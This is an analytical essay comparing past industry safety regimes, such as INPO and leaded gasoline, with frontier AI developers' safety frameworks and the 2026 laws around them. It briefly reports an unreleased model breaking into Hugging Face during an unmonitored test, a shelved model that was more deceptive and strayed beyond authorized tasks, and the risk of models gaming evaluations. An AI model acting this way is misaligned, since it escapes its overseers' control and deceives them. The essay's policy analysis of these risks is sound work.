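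Outsiders cannot easily check INPO's work. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and did not publish its reports. About a dozen times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry, so the public received less information. INPO's role may also be drifting toward promotion. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, INPO's head of industry strategy, described its mission as excellence in safety and reliability.

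INPO's reputation now helps to justify lighter public regulation. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans such as fewer plant inspections. Of nine companies in a federal program to start up new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Others said they might join later, and one thought it was too early to commit. If these companies stay out, the NRC could justify fewer inspections by citing a system that does not cover the newest operators.

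In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recommends that self-regulation have a credible outside threat, impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. INPO fits this advice better than early Responsible Care, which had no outside certification until 2002. All three recommendations concern whether companies meet their standards. They help explain why one industry became safer, but they would not by themselves make an industry smaller.

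### Leaded gasoline as a test

None of the nine features came from the history of leaded gasoline in the United States, so that history offers a rough check on them.

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking, which allows more powerful engines. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five men who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within five days, after hallucinations and convulsions. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, report that 35 others in the workforce of 49 fell severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned sales.

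General Motors was already paying the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under a contract that let the manufacturers approve the results before publication. Just after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that it saw little danger to the public. Many public health experts distrusted the finding because General Motors had paid for it.

On May 5, 1925, the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming held a conference on May 20, where Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, complained that Cumming had no power to forbid the product, or even to spend public money investigating it without an act of Congress. Company officials told the conference that the additive had no substitute. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from their own papers that they had studied alcohol as an alternative for years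 and knew that benzene blends worked.

The independent committee that the conference had asked for reported in January 1926. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell and colleagues found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. They had examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, and they warned that widespread use might prove more dangerous than their study suggested. They said the investigation must continue.

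According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), no state adopted the promised regulations. The president of Ethyl agreed to follow the recommended rules voluntarily, which apparently removed the pressure for state regulation. The rules allowed about three cubic centimeters of the additive per gallon, a limit based on commercial practice at the time, not on any health research.

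#### What the features would have predicted in 1926

The 1926 rules limited the lead in each gallon but not the total sold, and they set no condition for halting sales again. Critics now bore the burden of proof, and nobody would face a penalty for ignoring the rules. The committee had looked for signs of poisoning in a small group exposed for a short time, which is a poor measure of slow harm to millions of people. These features gave reason to expect rapid growth and rising total harm.

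Two features favored the opposite outcome. Coverage was almost complete because one company controlled the market, and substitutes for lead existed. But the companies profited from lead and had told officials there was no alternative. A substitute therefore seems to weaken opposition to limits only if influential people would gain from it, or at least believe it exists.

The prediction would have been right. Americans used 700,000 pounds of tetraethyl lead in 1924 and 510 million pounds in 1956, more than 700 times as much. The average gallon of gasoline stayed within the limit throughout those years. The rules also seem to have protected workers. As of 1959, the Public Health Service knew of no poisonings in manufacture, blending or ordinary use since the rules took effect, although some men had died cleaning storage tanks.

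In 1958 Ethyl asked to raise the limit to four cubic centimeters. The committee that considered the request found it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, and said it could not give a conclusive answer without them. It still accepted the increase, with advice to proceed slowly, and so treated the lack of evidence as a reason to allow more rather than to wait.

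Most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who held that lead in the blood was harmless below a threshold of 80 micrograms per deciliter for adults. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people were taking in far more lead than was natural. By 1970 the average gallon of gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead, and Americans burned 89 billion gallons a year, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. That is nearly 200,000 metric tons of lead, or about two pounds per person. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the health evidence, links leaded fuel worldwide to lower intelligence in children, heart disease and millions of premature deaths.

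#### Why the lead came out

In the 1970s, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had legal power over fuel, which the Surgeon General had lacked. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that when the EPA proposed limits on lead in 1972, it read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable proof of harm. Unleaded fuel also gained powerful supporters in carmakers, who were adding catalytic converters to clean up exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so cars from the 1975 model year needed unleaded fuel.

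In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that everybody expected to weaken the rules on lead in gasoline. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how the EPA instead strengthened them in October 1982, after many refiners who had opposed regulation came out against weakening it. Refiners that had already paid to make unleaded fuel probably did not want competitors to save money by using lead. The average lead content of leaded gasoline fell to about one gram per gallon in 1981 and below a tenth of a gram in 1987.

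The lead phase-out requires an important correction to the feature list, because it shows that a per-unit standard can limit the total if it tightens much faster than the activity can grow. The EPA cut lead mainly by lowering the limit per gallon. Going from 2.2 grams to 0.1 reduces total lead unless people burn 22 times as much gasoline, which was never likely. The 1926 standard, by contrast, stayed fixed for 33 years and then loosened.

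Leaded gasoline is a fairly easy test of these features because they are simple to score once the outcome is known. Henderson predicted in April 1925, without a list of features, that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

### Problems with choosing cases by their outcome

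The six main cases were chosen for this comparison because a safety standard seemed to work as permission in each. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why choosing cases by their outcome is risky. Scholars had seen that five fast-growing countries, including South Korea and Brazil, all repressed organized labor, and had concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored labor repression in a much larger set of developing countries. Repression was just as common where growth was slow, and it explained only 7 percent of the variation in growth.

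Per-unit standards could be misleading in the same way. Nearly all safety regimes use them, including many under which an activity shrank, so finding them in six cases of growth is weak evidence that they cause growth. Adding cases of decline helps, but ozone, test bans and mirror organisms are also famous cases chosen for their outcomes. The sample still leaves out technologies that people abandoned before anyone wrote rules for them.

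There are also far too few cases. Nine features with two possible values each can combine in 512 ways, but the table has only 11 rows. Those rows are not independent either, since NIH was involved in several and nuclear power, nuclear testing and gain-of-function research each appear twice. The person filling in the table already knows how each case turned out, which makes it tempting to settle doubtful entries to fit the outcome.

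Strong demand is the most serious rival explanation. If governments and companies badly want an activity, they will write weak rules for it, and the activity will grow even if the rules have no effect. Weak demand could equally explain the restraint on mirror bacteria, which nobody was selling, and on nuclear tests after the Cold War. The best evidence that demand doesn't explain everything comes from ozone and lead. China and India gave up a chemical they had planned to use much more of, and American refiners took lead out of gasoline while drivers still wanted high-octane fuel. Both changes needed a replacement, however, so they are better evidence that rules can redirect demand than that rules can overcome it.

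A better test would start with a complete list, such as every chemical that American regulators considered restricting in one decade. Researchers would score the features from documents written at the time, without looking at later sales, and would include a measure of demand. Until then, the burden of proof and limits on the total are the most promising explanations. The evidence that penalties alone do not restrain growth is somewhat firmer, because a few industries that grew despite strong enforcement are enough to show it.

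## How frontier AI safety frameworks compare

Nobody yet knows what effect AI developers' safety frameworks will have, so they can be scored without the hindsight that comes with the historical cases. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI.

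### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer lists the ways its models might cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests new models for the abilities involved. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. If a model crosses it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

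Anthropic (2023) set out a scale of AI safety levels (ASL), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as in a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Tests for warning signs, basic security, training the model to refuse harmful requests |
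| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy itself and operate alone | Security that keeps out most criminal hackers, and no deployment until experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Some of these safeguards protected a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Anthropic promised to have this protection in place before training a model at the relevant level, so poor security could stop training as well as a product launch.

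Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison with laboratories was limited, because the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were for systems nobody had built, while the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

A model can become dangerous in the middle of training, so the policy included a margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests should give a warning at 10. A model that showed no warning signs at 9 units would be tested again at 36, well before it reached 60. If the tests measured the danger correctly,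 no model could cross the whole margin between two tests.

If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the weights were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyze the risk. It could write new tests if the old ones proved too cautious. If the danger was real, it could resume only after defining the next level and putting its protections in place. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

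In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British proposal for such policies, called this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

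Anthropic pledged to pause, but the policy as a whole, like the recombinant DNA guidelines, allowed development under certain conditions. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. When it announced the policy, it described solving the safety problems as a way to "unlock further scaling".

After a year, Anthropic reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of its framework lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six and replaced the margin with a more general requirement.

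### What version 3.0 changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Security strong enough to stop government hackers (RAND Security Level 4) moved from the commitments to the recommendations. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

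Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

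It also argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organization RAND had described its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, as "currently not possible". Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

The main argument was about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company had rejected a version of this reasoning in a footnote to the original 2023 policy, which said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

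Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was weaker than many people believed. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, had already widened the emergency exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. They also report that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

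### What the current version requires

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It has four capability thresholds.

| A model that could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams would not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
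| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
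| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test the model's behavior systematically | A strong argument that covers governments, malicious employees and the AI itself |

Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A second, alternative test is met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 of its framework adds that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

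The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither requirement applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

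The firmest duties in Anthropic's framework concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the report. An outside review is required if the Trust requests one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

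### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had reserved a similar right six months earlier.

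In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and a planned model called Astra had shown signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

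Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and published only initial guidelines.

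Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels", which work much like Anthropic's thresholds. A revision in September 2025 added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews from public launches to some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind has made some of its safeguards depend on whether competitors adopt similar ones.

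### What developers held back in 2026

A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model and train the next one, whereas holding back development slows the growth in capability itself. The main decisions of 2026 included some of each kind.

| Decision | What the company held back |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Development: about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest training run |
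| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models |
| Anthropic, November | Development: the start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable models, for 14 days |

The August pause is the best example of a written threshold affecting development, since OpenAI's framework required safeguards during training for a model at the Critical level. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold may not have been the only cause. According to Constantin, nobody had been monitoring the model that broke in, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then required continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computing.

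On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a flawed product off the market but did not stop work on that line of models.

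Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's measures on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Such a pause does not by itself prevent a company from using the models internally, and Anthropic's own policy attributes much of the near-term risk of sabotage to internal use.

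The training delay goes further because it affects *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay would run from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would erase about half of a three-month lead.

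*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard, not as an RSP requirement. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down even at some disadvantage to itself, but not that its framework can make it do so.

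The 14-day waiting period applies after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". The rule, which Anthropic calls experimental, is meant as a small step toward preventing full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A company that finished such a model every four months would spend about 12 percent of its time waiting. During each wait, researchers could still use older models to improve AI.

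### Outside assessors and the law

Until 2026, almost everything in a framework was up to the company. Outside assessors and new laws now make some of it less voluntary, but very few of them can block a model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, including rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These assessors can find and publicize a broken promise, which no outsider could do reliably before, but each company still decides whether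 to halt.

| Law | In force | Main requirements | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of serious risks | Yes, in the European market |

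The state laws mostly require disclosure, and none makes a developer get permission before training or releasing a model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

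California's law gives a framework some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published rules. But the developer can change those rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the RSP.

The European Union has the only strong legal power on this list. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation. But blocking sales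 in Europe restricts a model's release without preventing its training, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority.

### Scoring the frameworks

The frameworks set standards that each model must meet but do not limit the total number of models, training runs or users. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess, but do not limit, the combined risk from all of the company's models and, in some cases, from the whole industry. No American agency has ever assessed the combined risk from high-containment laboratories.

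Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would set speed limits on self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not said where the first limit should be.

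*Whether outsiders can check the stop rule.* Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but training happens inside data centers and produces no outside signal like the tremor from a nuclear test. The conditions for stopping are also hard to check from outside. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on "clear evidence" about competitors' plans, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is at the Critical level. Embedded assessors help, but they can check only what each company lets them see.

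Each company writes its own framework and earns revenue from the models the framework governs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than tar readings did, because they examine what a model can do. But Anthropic could not tell from its biological tests whether the risk was high or low, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the results could mislead much as the smoking machine's tar readings did.

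*The direction of revisions.* Anthropic's changes have gone both ways.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests and a wider exception for careless competitors | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No requirement to protect ASL-3 models from sophisticated insiders | None |
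| 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to pause, and the strongest security only recommended | Regular reports on overall risk and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Power for the Trust to request an outside review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower definition of automated research, and fewer staff who must see the full reports | A public notice of every redaction |

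The rules have mostly loosened on when to stop and tightened on what to disclose. Practice became stricter in late 2026, as the training delay and OpenAI's compulsory monitoring show, but a company can reverse a practice more easily than a written rule.

The frameworks place the burden of proof partly on developers. Since 2024, Anthropic has had to argue that its models are safe enough, rather than wait for someone to show that they are dangerous. But it makes that argument mainly to its own executives, whereas a company applying for a reactor license had to convince a regulator.

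Breaking a framework can damage a company's reputation. The legal penalties are small in the American states and potentially very large in the European Union.

Coverage is incomplete. Twelve companies had frameworks in March 2026, but other developers had none, and the state laws apply only to large developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit on American companies alone might soon lose much of its effect.

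Customers can keep using existing models while a company holds back a new one, which makes a short delay easier to accept. Anthropic planned for this in its first policy by promising its partners continued access during a pause. But an older model is a poor substitute if a customer wants abilities that only the new one has.

In the table used for the historical cases, where a "yes" favors constraint, the frameworks score as follows.

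| Regime | Effect | Total limited | Stop rule outsiders can check | Rule-setter does not promote | Measure tracks harm | Revisions tighten | Burden on proponents | Penalties | All actors covered | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety frameworks, December 2026 | Unclear | No | No? | No | Part? | Part | Part | Part | No | No? |

Informed people would dispute several of these entries. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but came to prefer an honest, weaker promise to a pledge Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They would probably give more credit for the new reports than someone who thinks the pledge to pause is the most important part of the policy, though they note that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

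Amodei might object to a "no" for the rule-setter, because he argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company leading this race also encourages others to build more powerful AI. Both could be right about how competitors respond, but the entry is "no" because Anthropic has a stake in growth, which is all the entry records.

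The frameworks' effect on AI development is unclear because it depends on what would have happened without them. They have probably slowed developers slightly if the alternative was no written rules at all, since at least one threshold helped to interrupt training. They may have allowed more development if governments would otherwise have imposed stricter rules.

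## The argument from these precedents to AI, premise by premise

The historical cases suggest an argument against AI safety frameworks with four premises:

1. Past safety regimes caused dangerous activities to grow.
2. AI safety frameworks share the features that had this effect.
3. The added growth raises total risk.
4. Something stricter was attainable.

If all four premises are true, the frameworks make matters worse. Several of the best-known critics make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it.

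Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI risk management standards, argued in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies would probably do harm as they stood. He expected companies to push a weak version on policymakers, who would have trouble telling it from a strict one. He also objected that the name "responsible scaling" presupposes that scaling will continue, and suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He cited nuclear regulation as a model because it quantifies acceptable risk, which AI companies had not done. He did not claim that safety rules had made older industries grow.

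*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. In effect, it accuses Anthropic of using safety to gain legitimacy, since each of these groups could refuse the company something it needs. However, the statement concerns only one company and mentions no historical precedent. Its signatories also want different things. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so a signature does not imply support for stricter rules.

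Some signatories went further in their own statements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop trying to build AI that improves itself and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argues that Anthropic neglects the everyday harms of current AI, said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

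### Demand as a rival explanation

Strong demand explains most of the growth in the historical cases more simply than safety rules do.

Critics can reply that demand is not always enough to expand a technology when someone else can block it. The Cambridge city council stopped recombinant DNA work and then allowed it under the NIH guidelines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the 1963 test ban in return for a promise of more underground tests. These are good examples, but they come from only two of the six cases, so they support a weaker premise, that safety regimes have sometimes removed an obstacle to growth that demand was already driving. That premise is still enough to raise a concern about AI, where demand is enormous.

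Experiments can test the mechanism without relying on a handful of cases. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental laws. They told participants about companies' voluntary programs of self-restraint and measured the effect on support for government regulation. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to want much stricter laws. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the work covered six environmental issues and was among the few in its field to ask this question.

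The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, and an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported it only when nearly all did. Some AI developers still have no safety framework, so this evidence suggests that the frameworks have weakened support for regulation only a little so far, and might weaken it more if every developer adopted one. The experiments also measured opinions about the environment, and an official who expresses less support for regulation in a survey may still vote for a strict law.

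People have not generally concluded that AI companies can regulate themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical policies with different combinations of features. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The study didn't test whether hearing about a company's safety framework changes people's minds, so it cannot rule out the effect that Malhotra and his colleagues found.

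### What biosafety levels can and cannot do for software

AI frameworks share several features with the safety regimes under which hazardous activities grew. They set no limit on total activity, and the companies that write them profit from growth. They also serve as reassurance. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in September 2026, the company defended its record by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy, among other things, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

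Two months later, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is hard to know how much of that money the safety policy attracted. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the November statement, complains that Anthropic also presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Investors who found that pitch attractive may have cared little about the policy.

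The comparison with laboratories is less exact than Anthropic's borrowed terminology suggests. Matching precautions to the hazard works for software as well as for germs, but a germ's hazard is fairly stable. Anthrax is about as dangerous now as it was when the biosafety manual first appeared in 1984. A model, by contrast, can become more capable after its developer has tested it, because users give it better tools or train it further, and the next model will probably be stronger.

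Growth in AI therefore raises the harm per unit as well as the number of units. Suppose that, without safeguards, each generation of models would be three times as dangerous as the last, and that safeguards cut the danger to a tenth. After two generations, the models would be nine times as dangerous without safeguards, so safeguards would keep the risk at 0.9 times its starting level. After three, they would be 27 times as dangerous, and the risk would be 2.7 times its starting level even with safeguards. Requiring stronger safeguards at each threshold helps only if someone can invent them in time.

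Another difference is that copies of a stolen model are harder to contain. Germs multiply too, but health officials can trace and isolate infected people. Someone who steals a model's weights can store copies anywhere and run as many as the available computers allow, and the developer cannot recall them. Biosafety also aims to keep germs inside the laboratory, whereas AI companies earn money by giving the public access to their models. Biosafety levels therefore offer little guidance on how to stop a model from helping a customer do something dangerous.

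AI is easier to regulate than high-containment laboratories in one respect. The world has thousands of these laboratories, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and their data centers are hard to hide. An aggregate limit would be difficult to administer for laboratories, but a government could start one for AI by limiting the computing power that those few companies use for training. It would still need to check what happened inside the data centers.

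The second premise is therefore partly true, but AI changes so quickly that the historical cases are a poor guide to how long any safeguard will keep working.

### Whether more AI means more total risk

Common AI harms such as fraud add up much as accidents do. If model use doubles and the rate of fraud per use stays the same, fraud doubles. However, frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, and a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so its risk does not add up in the same way.

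Suppose ten companies each train a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. But the companies use similar methods, which may produce controllable models in all ten cases or in none. If so, the total risk stays at 1 percent, and the tenth model adds nothing to it. The actual risk is probably between these two figures.

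Critics can still argue that frameworks make dangerous models arrive sooner. A company with a good reputation for safety may attract money and staff more easily, and faster progress leaves researchers less time to learn how to control the models. The Future of Life Institute cites a report from METR as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had nearly doubled the pace of development. Safety research would have to speed up by as much to keep pace. This version of the premise does not require risks to be independent, so it is stronger than the one about numbers.

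The calculation should also include AI's expected benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would cause about 8 billion. On these figures, a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion), even without counting future generations.

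Many researchers think the total danger is far higher than that. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed a fiftieth of that risk. But the survey measured opinions, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a year would help. Delay might achieve very little if researchers can't study the more advanced models until they are built.

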